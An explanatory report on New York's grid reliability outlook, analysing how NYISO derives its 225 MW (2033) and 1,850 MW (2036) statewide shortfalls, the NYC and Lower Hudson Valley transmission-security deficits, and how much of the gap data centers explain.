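A gas plant in working order may still have no fuel on the coldest winter days, when demand for electricity is also high. Homes and businesses use the same pipelines for heating, and utilities have firm contracts that give those customers priority. Many power plants buy non-firm gas, which they receive only when the pipelines have room.

The base case therefore assumes that about 5,400 MW of gas-fired capacity will be out of service at the winter peak. This is more than the 4,624 MW of gas-only plants that NYISO lists for summer 2026. Gas turbines can produce more power in cold air, which may explain part of the difference. The 5,400 MW may also include some capacity at plants that can burn oil, but not at full output.

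New York's main protection is its dual-fuel plants, which can switch from gas to oil. They have 18,337 MW of capacity, almost half of the state's total, and about 90 percent of it is downstate. They offer less protection in a long cold spell than in a short one, because a plant can burn through the oil in its tanks, and snow and ice can delay the trucks and barges that refill them.

Winter Storm Fern tested these arrangements in late January 2026. The storm dropped 10 to 18 inches of snow across the state, and the cold that followed kept demand high for days. Gas supplies tightened and operators relied more on oil. Snow-covered solar panels produced very little power. Wind was generally strong but highly variable, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report*.

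The storm also showed that adding up megawatts of capacity is not enough to estimate the available supply. Long Island had generating capacity available, but the lines could not carry all of it to other parts of the downstate area that needed it, so operators turned to more expensive plants. They intervened often during the winter and called on customers in emergency programs to cut their use. NYISO kept the system reliable throughout.

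Fern supports the idea that not all gas plants can count on getting fuel in severe cold, but a single storm cannot establish whether 5,400 MW is the right amount. Some non-firm plants will get gas on a cold day, especially if the worst weather misses part of the region. But the base case could overestimate the oil supply if a cold spell lasts long enough.

So far, low winter demand has limited the effect of losing gas plants. The latest winter peak in *Power Trends 2026* is 24,250 MW, compared with 31,405 MW for the summer of 2025. That difference of more than 7,000 MW is larger than the assumed loss of gas capacity, but it shrinks as electric heating and data centers raise winter demand. Popa and Burrell's preliminary results showed no measurable winter risk through 2032, but by 2036 winter accounted for about 40 percent of the year's risk.

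### Emergency help from neighbors

New York's grid operators can ask the neighboring grids of New England, Ontario, Quebec and PJM for emergency power, but only after taking several other steps. In its 2024 assessment, NYISO assumed that the state could import up to 3,500 MW in an emergency in every year of the study. In the 2026 assessment, it lowered that limit by 100 MW each year, from 3,400 MW in 2027 to 2,500 MW in 2036.

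NYISO expects its neighbors to have less surplus power to share because they too face major changes to their systems. Weather can also strain New York and its neighbors at the same time, since heat waves and cold fronts usually cross state lines. During the June 2025 heat wave, neighboring grids cut their lower-cost exports to New York to meet their own peak demand. New York then had to buy emergency power, generally at a higher price.

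This evidence supports a lower limit, but it does not explain why the limit should fall by exactly 100 MW every year. The even decline looks more like a planning judgment than a forecast of what each neighbor will have to spare. The amount actually available could change abruptly when a large plant opens or closes in Ontario or PJM. It could be close to zero on the worst day and well above 2,500 MW on another.

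Patton and colleagues made a related objection about imports that companies sell into New York's capacity market. These imports depend on the price difference between New York and its neighbors, so a shortage in New York should attract more of them. Emergency imports are less responsive, since a neighbor that is short of power cannot help at any price. The objection is therefore stronger when only New York is short than when a heat wave strains the whole region.

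Popa and Burrell treat the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a line from Quebec to New York City that began delivering electricity in May 2026, separately. In their model, it can carry up to 1,250 MW in summer and none in winter. Quebec relies heavily on electric heating, so it needs the most power for itself in the same cold weather that leaves New York's gas plants short of fuel.

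## Calculating the 225 MW and 1,850 MW shortfalls

NYISO uses its estimates of demand and supply to simulate each future year many times with different weather and breakdowns. In some of those simulated years, the state runs out of power and operators have to cut customers off. The average number of days a year on which that happens is the loss-of-load expectation, and the reliability rules allow at most 0.1. If the average is higher, NYISO adds imaginary supply that never fails until the average falls to the limit. The shortfalls it published, 225 MW for 2033 and 1,850 MW for 2036, are the amounts it had to add.

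### How the simulation works

The program is GE-MARS, General Electric's Multi-Area Reliability Simulation. The Reliability Council also uses it to set the state's reserve margin for the year ahead, and NYSRC's *New York Control Area Installed Capacity Requirement* (2025) explains in detail how it works. Some settings in that one-year study may differ from those in the needs assessment, but the method is the same.

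The forecast peak is based on particular summer weather, so the program also models hotter and cooler summers. It uses seven levels of demand and weights the results by the probability of each. The table gives summer demand at each level as a percentage of the forecast, rounded from the Reliability Council's figures.

| Level | Probability | Western, central and northern New York (zones A to E) | New York City | Long Island |
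|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hottest) | 0.62% | 114% | 109% | 117% |
| 2 | 6.06% | 110% | 105% | 111% |
| 3 | 24.17% | 105% | 102% | 106% |
| 4 | 38.29% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 | 24.17% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 6 | 6.06% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 7 (coolest) | 0.62% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The hottest level, applied to the 2026 zone forecasts, puts statewide demand about 3,800 MW above the forecast peak. That is more than twice the 2036 shortfall, though the probability of this level is only about 1 in 160. The middle figure for New York City is below 100 percent, probably because Con Edison already bases its forecast on a hotter-than-average summer.

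The seven levels cover only the weather. NYSRC treats uncertainty about the economy as relatively small, which is reasonable for a study of the coming year but less so for one that reaches 2036. Every simulation of 2036 assumes the same 2,700 MW of new large loads, though the true figure could turn out to be 1,300 MW or 4,100 MW. NYISO partly allowed for this in its 2024 assessment. It widened the range of winter demand to reflect electric heating, vehicle charging and large loads, according to NYISO's *2025 NYSRC Long-Term Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2026).

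The program then simulates breakdowns, using each plant's record of moving between full output, partial output and none. It does not treat each hour independently, because a plant that fails at noon is usually still broken at one o'clock. In one of the Reliability Council's examples, a 200 MW plant was fully available for 5,000 hours in a year, dropping from there to half output ten times and failing completely five times. With those 15 interruptions, it stayed fully available for an average of 333 hours at a time.

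For each such plant, the program picks a random running time based on that average. It then picks at random whether the plant drops to half output or to zero, and how long the problem lasts. It also simulates transmission line failures.

Huang (2026) told federal regulators in *Affidavit of Yan Huang* that the program next goes through the year in order, comparing each hour's demand with the supply that is working. It can move spare power between load zones until the lines are full. If supply still falls short, it applies emergency operating procedures, the steps operators take before cutting customers off.

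One of those steps is to import emergency power, so the program also simulates the neighboring grids. In the model behind the capacity market, NYISO removes supply from each neighbor until that grid is no more reliable than the 0.1-day standard (Zhang, 2025). It also moves the neighbors' three highest-demand days to the same dates as New York's. Without these adjustments, the model could cover a New York shortfall with power that the neighbors would need themselves in a regional heat wave.

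The program counts a day if some customers would still lose power after every emergency step. It counts each such day once, whether the shortage is 10 MW for an hour or 2,000 MW for a whole evening.

An average over only a few simulated years would be unreliable, because most years have little or no shortage and a few have several bad days. The Reliability Council's study needed 2,069 simulated years to reduce the standard error, a measure of random error in the average, to 5 percent, and 8,581 to reduce it to 2.5 percent. If NYISO's results also have a 2.5 percent standard error, the 95 percent range for the 2033 figure of 0.115 days is about 0.109 to 0.121. That whole range is above the limit, so random error is unlikely to explain the 2033 violation. Wrong assumptions are a bigger concern, because simulating more years doesn't correct them.

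### A small example

Suppose a town has five 100 MW plants, each out of service 10 percent of the time, and needs 350 MW on each of ten peak days a year. It has no emergency procedures and cannot import power from neighbors.

| Plants out of service | Probability | Supply (MW) | Shortage (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 500 | None |
| 1 | 32.8% | 400 | None |
| 2 | 7.29% | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.81% | 200 | 150 |
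| 4 | 0.045% | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0 | 350 |

The town runs short whenever two or more plants are out. This has a probability of 0.0815 on any peak day, so with ten peak days a year, the loss-of-load expectation is 0.81 days a year, about eight times the limit.

Suppose the town adds 50 MW of perfect capacity, which never breaks down or runs out of fuel or charge. With two plants out, it then has 350 MW, exactly what it needs. It runs short only when three or more plants are out, so the expectation falls to 0.086 days a year and the town passes. Adding 49 MW would not be enough, so by NYISO's method the town's shortfall is 50 MW.

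A real 50 MW plant would not solve the problem. If it were also out 10 percent of the time, the expectation would fall only to 0.16 days, because on one day in ten the town would have no more capacity than before. Two such plants would lower it to 0.093 days, so the town would have to build 100 MW to fill a 50 MW shortfall.

The difference is smaller on a large grid, where each plant matters less. If New York's new plants were out of service 10 percent of the time, the state would need roughly 250 MW of them in 2033 and 2,060 MW in 2036, estimated by dividing each shortfall by 0.9. It would need far more capacity if the new plants were solar or wind.

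### The results for each year

The statewide results below are Popa and Burrell's preliminary figures from July. Unserved energy is the electricity that customers would have used if operators had not cut them off. Every column except the last shows an average across the simulated versions of each year.

| Year | Days with a shortage | Of which in winter | Hours of shortage | Unserved energy (MWh) | Perfect capacity (MW) |
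|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.060 | 25 | 1,900 to spare |
| 2028 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.083 | 34 | 1,675 to spare |
| 2029 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.090 | 36 | 1,475 to spare |
| 2030 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.044 | 26 | 1,975 to spare |
| 2031 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.094 | 65 | 1,200 to spare |
| 2032 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.222 | 170 | 350 to spare |
| 2033 | 0.115 | 0.002 | 0.353 | 311 | 225 short |
| 2034 | 0.182 | 0.012 | 0.600 | 524 | 725 short |
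| 2035 | 0.290 | 0.047 | 0.978 | 877 | 1,175 short |
| 2036 | 0.596 | 0.238 | 1.986 | 1,823 | 1,850 short |

The outlook improves in 2030, probably because NYISO assumes that new transmission to Long Island will be in service by then. The capacity that Long Island could lose without breaking the statewide limit rises from 375 MW in 2029 to 950 MW in 2030. After that, demand growth, the aging model and the falling limit on imports steadily worsen the results.

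The state goes from a surplus of 350 MW in 2032 to a shortfall of 225 MW in 2033, a change of 575 MW in one year. An error of a few hundred megawatts in the assumptions could therefore move the first year of shortfall to 2032 or 2034. The 2036 shortfall is much less sensitive to such errors, since eliminating it would take an error of 1,850 MW.

The number of shortage days grows faster than the shortfall in megawatts. Between 2032 and 2035, each further loss of roughly 500 MW raises the loss-of-load expectation by more than half. With plenty of spare supply, only an unlikely combination of heat and breakdowns causes a shortage, but more ordinary combinations are enough as the spare supply disappears.

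The figure of 0.596 days for 2036 is an average across simulated years, some with several shortage days and many with none. The chance of at least one shortage day that year is therefore below 60 percent. If shortage days occurred independently, it would be about 45 percent. The actual chance is probably lower still, because a very hot summer tends to produce several shortage days together.

### How large the shortages would be

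In the simulated shortages for 2033, the missing power averages about 880 MW, much more than the 225 MW shortfall. This average is the unserved energy, 311 megawatt-hours, divided by the 0.353 hours of shortage. On an average shortage day, customers would go without that much power for about three hours.

For 2036, the same division gives an average shortage of about 920 MW, again lasting a little more than three hours. The average is almost the same in both years, while the published shortfall grows from 225 MW to 1,850 MW. The main change is that shortages become about five times as frequent.

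The published figure depends on how many of those shortages NYISO has to prevent. In 2033 the state is at 0.115 days, slightly above the limit of 0.1, so NYISO has to prevent about 13 percent of the shortage days. Covering the mildest ones is enough, and that takes fairly little capacity. In 2036 it has to prevent 83 percent of them, including many of the severe ones, which takes capacity equal to about twice the average shortage.

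Similarly, the small town's average shortage is 61 MW before the extra capacity arrives, although its shortfall by NYISO's method is 50 MW. Afterwards, shortages are much rarer but average about 105 MW, because they occur only on the worst days.

A grid that meets the standard can therefore still have serious shortages. The Reliability Council's study for 2026–2027 simulated a grid that exactly met the standard of 0.1 days a year. It found an average shortage of about 500 MW lasting 3.7 hours. The worst cases exceeded 1,200 MW or lasted 11 hours.

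New York has no limit on hours of shortage or unserved energy, though NYISO now reports both. Unserved energy in 2036 would be only about 11 millionths of the year's demand, but it would be concentrated among a few customers over a few hours, possibly in dangerous heat or cold.

### The emergency steps

The results above assume that operators have done nearly everything they can to avoid cutting off customers' power. The simulation applies the emergency steps in a fixed order and recalculates the result after each one. In practice, operators may change the order to suit the emergency.

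The steps begin with special case resources, which are customers and small generators that NYISO can call on to reduce demand on the grid. Operators can also lower the voltage by 5 percent, which makes some equipment draw less power. They can do this remotely at some substations and manually at others. They can also ask large companies and the public to use less electricity. The remaining steps draw on operating reserves and power from neighboring grids.

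The table shows the average number of days a year on which the simulated grid would still be short of power after each step. The megawatt figures are the most each step could provide in summer 2036.

| Step | MW | 2027 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency step | | 3.524 | 6.762 | 21.527 |
| Special case resources | 593 | 2.969 | 5.193 | 17.102 |
| Manual voltage reduction | 78 | 2.895 | 4.979 | 16.497 |
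| Thirty-minute reserves | 655 | 1.288 | 2.989 | 10.696 |
| Voluntary cuts by large customers | 267 | 1.048 | 2.524 | 9.525 |
| Public appeals | 74 | 0.980 | 2.435 | 9.427 |
| Remote voltage reduction | 488 | 0.707 | 1.810 | 7.614 |
| Emergency imports | 2,500 | 0.068 | 0.200 | 1.216 |
| Part of the ten-minute reserves | 860 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.596 |

In 2036, the state would need emergency measures on about 21.5 days, and the measures would prevent customers from losing power on 97 percent of them. On most of those days, customers would notice little or nothing. The final assessment has almost the same trend, with reliance on emergency actions rising from about 3.5 days in 2027 to about 21 days in 2036, according to Headwaters Wire.

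Imports matter most, reducing the expected shortages in 2027 by 90 percent, from 0.707 days to 0.068. Popa and Burrell concluded that without them, the state would exceed the limit in every year from 2027 to 2036. The lowest figure before imports is 0.373 days, in 2030. That figure doesn't count the ten-minute reserves operators would still have, which would lower it somewhat, but not enough to meet the limit. With imports but without the ten-minute reserves, violations would begin in 2031.

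The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps. Thirty-minute reserves prevent 5.8 days of shortage in 2036 with only 655 MW, while imports prevent 6.4 days with up to 2,500 MW. The reserves come earlier, when 655 MW is enough to cover many of the remaining shortages, and the days left for imports are harder to cover.

Some steps also become less effective with repeated use. In the Reliability Council's study, public appeals work only three times a year, on the assumption that people then stop responding. A similar limit would explain why appeals reduce the expected shortages by about 6 percent in 2027 but only 1 percent in 2036, when operators would need them on more than nine days.

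NYISO argues that this part of the test, which measures adequacy only after operators have used every emergency step, means planning to use extraordinary measures routinely. During the heat waves of June and July 2025, conditions became strained even though the state appeared to have enough supply. NYISO wants planners to assess normal operating conditions as well, and to consider unserved energy in addition to the number of shortage days. The current criterion includes neither change, so the 225 MW and 1,850 MW figures do not reflect them.

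### "Demand and required reserves"

Business Standard's phrase "demand and required reserves" fits the 225 MW figure only loosely, because the simulated operators' emergency steps use more than half of the required reserves before the program counts a failure. The operators use 655 MW of thirty-minute reserves and 860 MW of ten-minute reserves, or 1,515 MW of the 2,620 MW required for summer 2026. In the Reliability Council's version of the model, they keep 400 MW of ten-minute reserves even while disconnecting customers, to give the grid some protection against another sudden failure.

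Before any emergency steps, the simulated grid falls short of demand plus full reserves on 3.5 days in 2027. That is far above the limit of 0.1 days, but the limit doesn't apply at that stage, and New York passes the actual test with 1,900 MW to spare.

The press wording also understates how serious the failures are. A grid that is short of required reserves can still serve every customer, whereas the needs assessment counts days when it cannot. More accurately, New York would need 225 MW of perfect capacity in 2033 to keep expected power cuts, after emergency measures, to one day in ten years.

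### Winter risk

Almost all of the simulated risk in 2033 comes from summer. By 2036, winter accounts for 0.238 of the 0.596 expected shortage days. Winter also accounts for most of the increase between 2035 and 2036, at 0.191 of 0.306 days.

The risk limit applies to the whole year, but in 2036 either the summer risk or the winter risk alone would exceed it. Perfect capacity works all year, so 1,850 MW of it would address both. A real source that helps only in summer could be enough to fix the 2033 shortfall but not the 2036 one, because even with no summer risk, the winter risk would be more than twice the limit.

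The Reliability Council's one-year studies had always found all of the risk in summer until the study for 2026–2027, which found about 14 percent of it in winter. Huang attributed the shift to changes in the model, in which planners began to limit the fuel available to plants in winter and added the Champlain Hudson line from Quebec as a summer-only source.

The one-year study found winter risk in 2026–2027, while NYISO's ten-year study finds none before 2033, probably because the two studies model different amounts of supply. The one-year study is meant to find the smallest acceptable reserve margin, so it removes supply from the model until the total risk reaches exactly 0.1 days. That also removes some of the state's winter surplus. The ten-year study keeps all the supply NYISO expects to have, so winter risk appears only once demand growth and plant losses have used up the surplus.

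### Where the extra capacity would go

The 1,850 MW figure is based on spreading the extra capacity across the state in proportion to demand. Popa and Burrell also tested putting all of it in a single load zone. The location makes almost no difference in 2033, when 200 MW would be enough on Long Island and 225 MW in any other zone.

The location of new capacity matters more by 2036. The state would need 1,825 MW if all of it were on Long Island, 1,925 MW if it were in New York City, and 2,200 MW if it were in the central zone around Syracuse. No amount would be enough in the far west or the far north, presumably because the lines out of those zones would reach their limits before enough power got to the rest of the state.

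## The separate shortfalls in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley

New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley are forecast to run short of power in 2032, a year before the state as a whole. Headwaters Wire reported that, in the final assessment, the city would lack about 400 MW for seven hours in summer 2032 and about 1,850 MW for 15 hours in a row in summer 2036. The Lower Hudson Valley, which includes the city, would lack about 130 MW in 2032 and about 1,950 MW in 2036.

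These figures come from the transmission security test, which is very different from the simulation behind the statewide figures. Planners look at a single hour, the summer peak, and assume that two major pieces of equipment have already failed, one after the other. They choose the two failures that would hurt the area most, without considering how unlikely they are.

### How planners calculate the margin

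The transmission security margin is the supply left over in that hour. Planners add the power that the area's own plants can supply to the power that lines can bring in, then subtract the two assumed losses and peak demand. If the result is below zero, the area fails the test.

NYISO's *Short-Term Assessment of Reliability* (2026), published in April, contains the full calculation for each year to 2034. The table below rearranges its figures for New York City in summer 2032, assuming every planned project is running by then.

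| Item | MW |
|---|---|
| Power plants in the city | 8,629 |
| Allowance for breakdowns and for low wind and solar output | −1,579 |
| Champlain Hudson line (1,250 MW) and other outside supply | +1,390 |
| Power that the other lines can bring in | +4,789 |
| First loss: the Champlain Hudson line | −1,250 |
| Second loss: Ravenswood 3, a large power plant unit in Queens | −985 |
| Supply left | 10,994 |
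| City demand at the statewide peak | −11,010 |
| Margin | −16 |

The city ends up 16 MW short. Without the two failures, it would have about 2,200 MW to spare, so a deficit in this test does not mean that an ordinary hot afternoon would bring blackouts. The test also leaves out the customers that NYISO can call on to cut their demand in an emergency.

Other assumptions make the deficit smaller. The calculation uses expected summer weather rather than a severe heat wave, and it uses city demand at the hour when statewide demand peaks. At the city's own peak, demand is 250 MW higher, which would make the deficit 266 MW. With the higher of NYISO's demand forecasts, the deficit would be 806 MW.

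The April table is milder than the final assessment because it uses the 2025 demand forecast and makes no allowance for aging plants.

A deficit given in megawatts is the shortfall in the worst hour. To find out how long the shortfall lasts, NYISO applies a typical 24-hour pattern of demand to the peak day. In one of its cases for 2030, the city is short for 13 hours, by 1,130 MW at worst and about 840 MW on average.

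### Why the city can be shorter than the larger area around it

In 2032 the city's deficit is three times that of the Lower Hudson Valley, even though the valley's total includes the city. This is possible because the two areas have different worst cases. For the valley, the worst pair of failures in summer is the loss of two high-voltage lines that bring power from farther north. This limits the valley's imports but leaves all its power plants running, including those north of the city whose power the city's lines may be too full to carry.

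The city also has to meet a stricter standard. After two failures, the valley's remaining lines only have to stay within their emergency limits. Con Edison, the city's utility, designs its main network so that flows can return to normal levels after both failures, which reduces how much power the lines can carry in the test.

By 2036 the valley's forecast deficit is slightly larger than the city's. Most of the demand counted for the valley is in the city, and Popa and Burrell described the valley's problem as mainly a worsening of the city's. The valley's calculation also includes about 400 MW of demand from customers of a New Jersey utility, because power sent to them crosses New York's lines.

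### What changed between July and November

The local figures moved between the draft and the final assessment, while the statewide ones did not.

| | July draft | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, first deficit | about 130 MW in 2031 | about 400 MW in 2032 |
| New York City, 2036 | over 1,800 MW | about 1,850 MW |
| Lower Hudson Valley, first deficit | about 300 MW in 2032 | about 130 MW in 2032 |
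| Lower Hudson Valley, 2036 | over 2,000 MW | about 1,950 MW |

The city's position in 2031 must have improved by at least 130 MW, and the valley's in 2032 by about 170 MW. Headwaters Wire gave no reason for either change. A new power plant or a cut in forecast demand of that size would also have reduced the statewide shortfall for 2033, which stayed at about 225 MW. The revision therefore more likely came from something that mainly affects the local tests, such as the limits on particular lines or the allowance for breakdowns.

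The city's later start date matters less than it seems, because the risk to customers is almost the same whether the city passes the test in 2031 with 10 MW to spare or fails it by 10 MW.

### The two figures of 1,850 MW

By coincidence, the city and the state are both about 1,850 MW short in 2036. The statewide figure reflects the average risk over a whole year, after operators have used their emergency steps. The city's figure is the gap in one hour after two specific failures, before any of those steps.

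The two local shortfalls can't be added together, because a new power plant in the city counts toward both. In July, Popa and Burrell said that 2,000 MW of perfect capacity in New York City would probably meet the statewide need and both local ones. The final figures fit that estimate, since none of the three deficits is above 1,950 MW.

Meeting the statewide need would not necessarily close New York City's shortfall. If the state spread 1,850 MW of new capacity across all its zones in proportion to demand, the city would get about a third, or roughly 620 MW. That would meet the statewide need but leave the city more than 1,200 MW short.

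### What causes the local deficits

Three causes are fairly easy to measure from NYISO's April tables. One is the loss of the Gowanus and Narrows power barges in Brooklyn. For the city's own peak in summer 2026, NYISO found a deficit of 650 MW without the barges or any planned projects, and 187 MW with the barges but no planned projects, so the barges reduce the deficit by about 460 MW in this test. That would be enough to cover the city's deficit in 2032, but only a quarter of the deficit in 2036.

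Another cause of New York City's shortfall is the planned closure of small state-owned gas plants after 2030. In the April table, the city's margin falls by 418 MW between 2030 and 2031. The closures account for about 370 MW of that drop, and growth in demand accounts for the other 50 MW or so.

In the 2025 forecast, demand in the city grows slowly but steadily, rising by 380 MW, or about 3.5 percent, between 2026 and 2034. NYISO's range of forecasts for the city depends mainly on how quickly people switch to electric vehicles and electric heating, and much less on data centers, most of which are planned for upstate. The 2026 forecast raised expected demand in the city and the Lower Hudson Valley further.

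These three causes explain only a small part of the 1,850 MW deficit, since the April table already includes them and is only 176 MW short in 2034. Most of the rest probably comes from the aging model. In an earlier version of that model, about 60 percent of the lost capacity was in New York City, according to NYISO's *Short-Term Reliability Process Report* (2026). If that share also applies to the 2,600 MW in the new study, the city would lose about 1,560 MW by 2036, more than four fifths of its deficit.

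The timing also suggests that the city's deficit comes mostly from the aging model rather than from demand growth. The city has no declared deficit in 2031 and one of 400 MW in 2032, the year the aging model takes effect. Demand grows by only about 80 MW between those two summers in the 2025 forecast. Doubts about whether the model predicts too many closures therefore apply even more strongly to the city than to the state.

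Con Edison's estimate is lower than NYISO's. In January 2026, Con Edison projected that the city's main high-voltage network area would be 125 MW short in 2032 and 750 MW short by 2036. The two studies don't cover exactly the same network, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but both show a shortfall starting in 2032, which makes that date more credible. The size of the 2036 shortfall is much less certain, since Con Edison's figure is only about 40 percent of NYISO's.

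### The warnings of October 2025

The local deficits for the 2030s follow earlier ones. Smart Cities Dive reported that NYISO's quarterly study in October 2025 found weaknesses in New York City from 2026, on Long Island from 2027 and in the Lower Hudson Valley from 2030. The ranges below show how short of power the city would be if the barges closed and no planned project came into service. The low end assumes baseline demand, and the high end assumes higher demand or a later, higher city peak.

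| Summer | City deficit (MW) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 410–650 | 6–8 |
| 2027 | 440–680 | 6–9 |
| 2028 | 460–790 | 8–11 |
| 2029 | 480–950 | 8–13 |
| 2030 | 500–1,130 | 8–13 |

NYISO asked for solutions and got few that could be ready in time. Con Edison proposed about 16 miles of underground cable and a new switching station, but said it could not finish them before 2035. AlphaGen, which owns the barges, offered to keep them running. It also proposed replacing those at Gowanus with three new barges, totaling 819 MW, that could burn hydrogen. The new barges could not start before mid-2031 and had neither permits nor financing. A smaller developer, Daroga Power, proposed up to 200 MW of gas-fueled generators at about 40 sites, but did not say where the sites were.

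In April 2026, NYISO chose to keep the existing barges open until May 1, 2029. The barges fall under a state rule that limits air pollution from old peaking plants, and NYISO had already used an exception in the rule to keep them open until May 2027. The new date is the latest the rule allows, so keeping them open longer would probably require changing the rule.

For Long Island, NYISO selected a plan from the local utility that keeps five small gas turbines available, totaling about 250 MW. Three will get water-injection equipment to reduce pollution. Even with the turbines, Long Island will have less than 100 MW to spare until a new transmission project enters service. The deficit there had already shrunk after the utility told NYISO to remove some large loads from the forecast, which shows how quickly that part of the forecast can change.

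NYISO did not choose a separate solution for the Lower Hudson Valley. The proposed closure of the Danskammer plant had made the valley's deficit worse and moved its start up to 2027. Keeping the barges closes that deficit in 2027 and 2028, but closing it in 2029 and 2030 depends on the planned projects. Danskammer is outside the city, so it can't help with the city's deficit.

### Champlain Hudson, Empire Wind and Propel NY

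The largest of those projects is the Champlain Hudson cable, which opened in May 2026 and had an outage during its first summer. In September, Smith (2026), a senior NYISO executive, discussed the outage in *New York ISO's independence is critical when the grid is stressed*. In NYISO's test, the city would have been up to 187 MW short if the cable was out at peak demand and only the barges were available to make up the gap.

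The cable improves the city's margin by less than its full capacity of 1,250 MW. It is so large that planners assume it is one of the two failures, which cancels the capacity it adds. The city still gains because the other lines can carry 4,700 MW when the cable is one of the two losses, up from 3,900 MW in the previous worst case. The projects due for summer 2026, of which the cable is by far the biggest, turned a deficit of 410 MW into a margin of 390 MW.

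Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm that will connect to the grid in Brooklyn, was under construction in April 2026 and due in winter 2027. The federal government suspended the work on December 22, 2025, and a court let it resume on January 15 while the case continued. The wind farm is rated at 816 MW, but planners count on only 10 percent of that, or about 82 MW, at the city's summer peak. A long delay would therefore have little effect on the city's summer margin, though it could matter more to the statewide test, which covers the whole year.

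Propel NY is a set of new power lines connecting Long Island, New York City and Westchester County, due in summer 2030. As of April 2026, its developers were still obtaining major permits and had not started construction. The project helps Long Island much more than the city, whose import limit rises by only 100 MW in 2030. Long Island passes the test throughout the 2026 assessment, but NYISO calculated that without Propel NY the island would have a shortfall from 2031. A delay of a year or two could therefore create a third local shortfall in the state.

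### Why new lines are only part of the answer

The city's margin depends directly on how much power the lines can bring in, so a new line can reduce the city's deficit, though it cannot reduce the statewide one in the same way. NYISO estimated that Con Edison's proposed cable would let the city import another 700 to 800 MW from 2035, roughly 40 percent of the city's deficit in 2036.

But the calculation assumes that enough power is available to fill the lines. The state still has a surplus in 2032 but none from 2033, and the preliminary 2032 figure of 350 MW is already smaller than the city's deficit. From 2033, a new line would let the city draw more power from upstate when upstate had too little to send, which would move the shortage instead of ending it. For this reason, Popa and Burrell warned that transmission alone may not meet the two local needs.

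Upstate data centers affect the city in the same way. A data center near Buffalo uses power that could otherwise have flowed south, although the margin calculation doesn't count it as city demand. In the far north, where hydropower plants help supply the rest of the state, developers have asked to connect more than 2,000 MW of additional large loads behind a single group of transformers. If they build even half of that, there could be too little power to fill the lines into New York City on a hot evening.

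Cutting demand at those data centers would leave more power for the city, but it would not shrink the city's calculated deficit. The test already assumes that the lines into the city are full, so only more supply or less demand within the city, or more capacity on those lines, can shrink it.

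## How much of the shortfall is due to data centers

Data centers are one of several large causes of the forecast shortfall, and no single percentage describes their share. In the most direct test, NYISO assumed that every new data center could cut its demand at peak, which reduced the statewide gap in 2036 by 54 percent, from about 1,850 MW to about 850 MW. But other changes in the forecast are big enough to have a similar effect by themselves.

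Business Standard's headline for Bloomberg's story mentioned only data centers, but the story's first sentence also gave aging power plants as a cause. The story described the state's whole fossil fleet as 4,600 MW of old plants, more than half of which might become unavailable by 2036. The fleet is actually about 25,000 MW, so the 4,600 MW figure probably covers only the plants in the aging model. If so, NYISO expects to lose about 57 percent of that group.

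### The changes behind the gap

In the preliminary July results, New York goes from a surplus of 1,900 MW in 2027 to a shortfall of 1,850 MW in 2036, a change of 3,750 MW. Popa and Burrell named three especially influential factors: 2,700 MW of new large loads, about 2,600 MW of risk from aging generation, and the closure of 517 MW of small state-owned gas plants. The limit on emergency imports also falls by 900 MW between 2027 and 2036, to 1,000 MW below the limit in the 2024 assessment.

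These four changes add up to about 6,700 MW, more than three times the 2036 gap. Including the rest of the 1,471 MW of planned closures could bring the total close to 7,700 MW, depending on how many of those plants close before 2027.

The total can be so much larger than the gap because the first 1,900 MW only uses up the surplus. New solar, wind, batteries and power lines offset part of the rest, while ordinary growth in demand widens the gap. A megawatt from an old plant that often breaks down, or from an import that may not arrive, is also worth less than a megawatt of the perfect capacity NYISO uses to measure the gap.

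The 225 MW gap in 2033 is even harder to attribute to one cause. By then the state-owned gas plants have closed, which removes 517 MW, and the import limit has fallen by 600 MW since 2027. Reversing either change or removing the new data centers would probably eliminate the gap.

### Why the shares depend on the order

A grid with 2,000 MW to spare would end up 2,000 MW short if new data centers added 2,000 MW of demand and old plants with 2,000 MW of capacity closed.

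The share of the shortfall attributed to data centers depends on the order in which an analyst removes the causes. Removing either the data centers or the plant closures would eliminate the shortfall. An analyst who removes the data centers first will therefore attribute 100 percent of it to them, while one who removes the closures first will attribute none of it to them, because no shortfall remains.

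The table shows the same reasoning applied to New York's 2036 gap, on the assumption that every megawatt counts in full and nothing else in the forecast changes.

| Change | MW | Share of the gap if removed first | Average share over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging plants | 2,600 | 100% | 30% |
| New data centers | 1,700 | 92% | 28% |
| New factories | 1,000 | 54% | 17% |
| Lower limit on emergency imports | 900 | 49% | 15% |
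| Closure of state-owned gas plants | 517 | 28% | 9% |

The shares in the third column add up to more than 300 percent, so they can't all be parts of the same gap. Removing the effect of aging plants first eliminates the gap, which leaves every other cause with a share of zero.

Averaging over every possible order avoids having to choose one. The five changes can be removed in 120 orders, and the last column gives each change's average share of the gap. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide shared costs. By this measure, data centers account for a little over a quarter of the gap, slightly less than aging plants. All large loads together, including factories, account for about 45 percent.

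The averages are rough because they depend on which changes are included. Adding ordinary growth in demand, for example, would reduce the other shares. The averages are most useful for checking claims that data centers cause nearly all of the gap or hardly any of it.

### What has changed since 2024

In its previous assessment, in 2024, NYISO blamed shrinking margins on electric heating and vehicles, large commercial projects and the closure of the state-owned gas plants, according to the Post Journal. It expected almost no surplus by 2034, whereas the July 2026 assessment forecasts a 725 MW shortfall for that year.

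Data centers may not explain most of that change. NYISO's 2025 forecast already included 2,567 MW of large loads by 2035, close to the 2,700 MW it now expects by 2036. But since the 2024 assessment, NYISO has added the aging model and lowered the import limit for 2034 by 800 MW. It has also become stricter about large loads. The final 2024 assessment treated some of them as flexible, and RTO Insider reported at the time that treating them as flexible had removed a shortfall in 2034.

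The comparison shows why the forecast worsened, but not everything that would leave New York short of power in 2036. Data centers that were already in the 2024 forecast still use power and so contribute to the shortfall. A large part of what changed in the 2026 assessment is how NYISO treats old plants, imports and flexibility.

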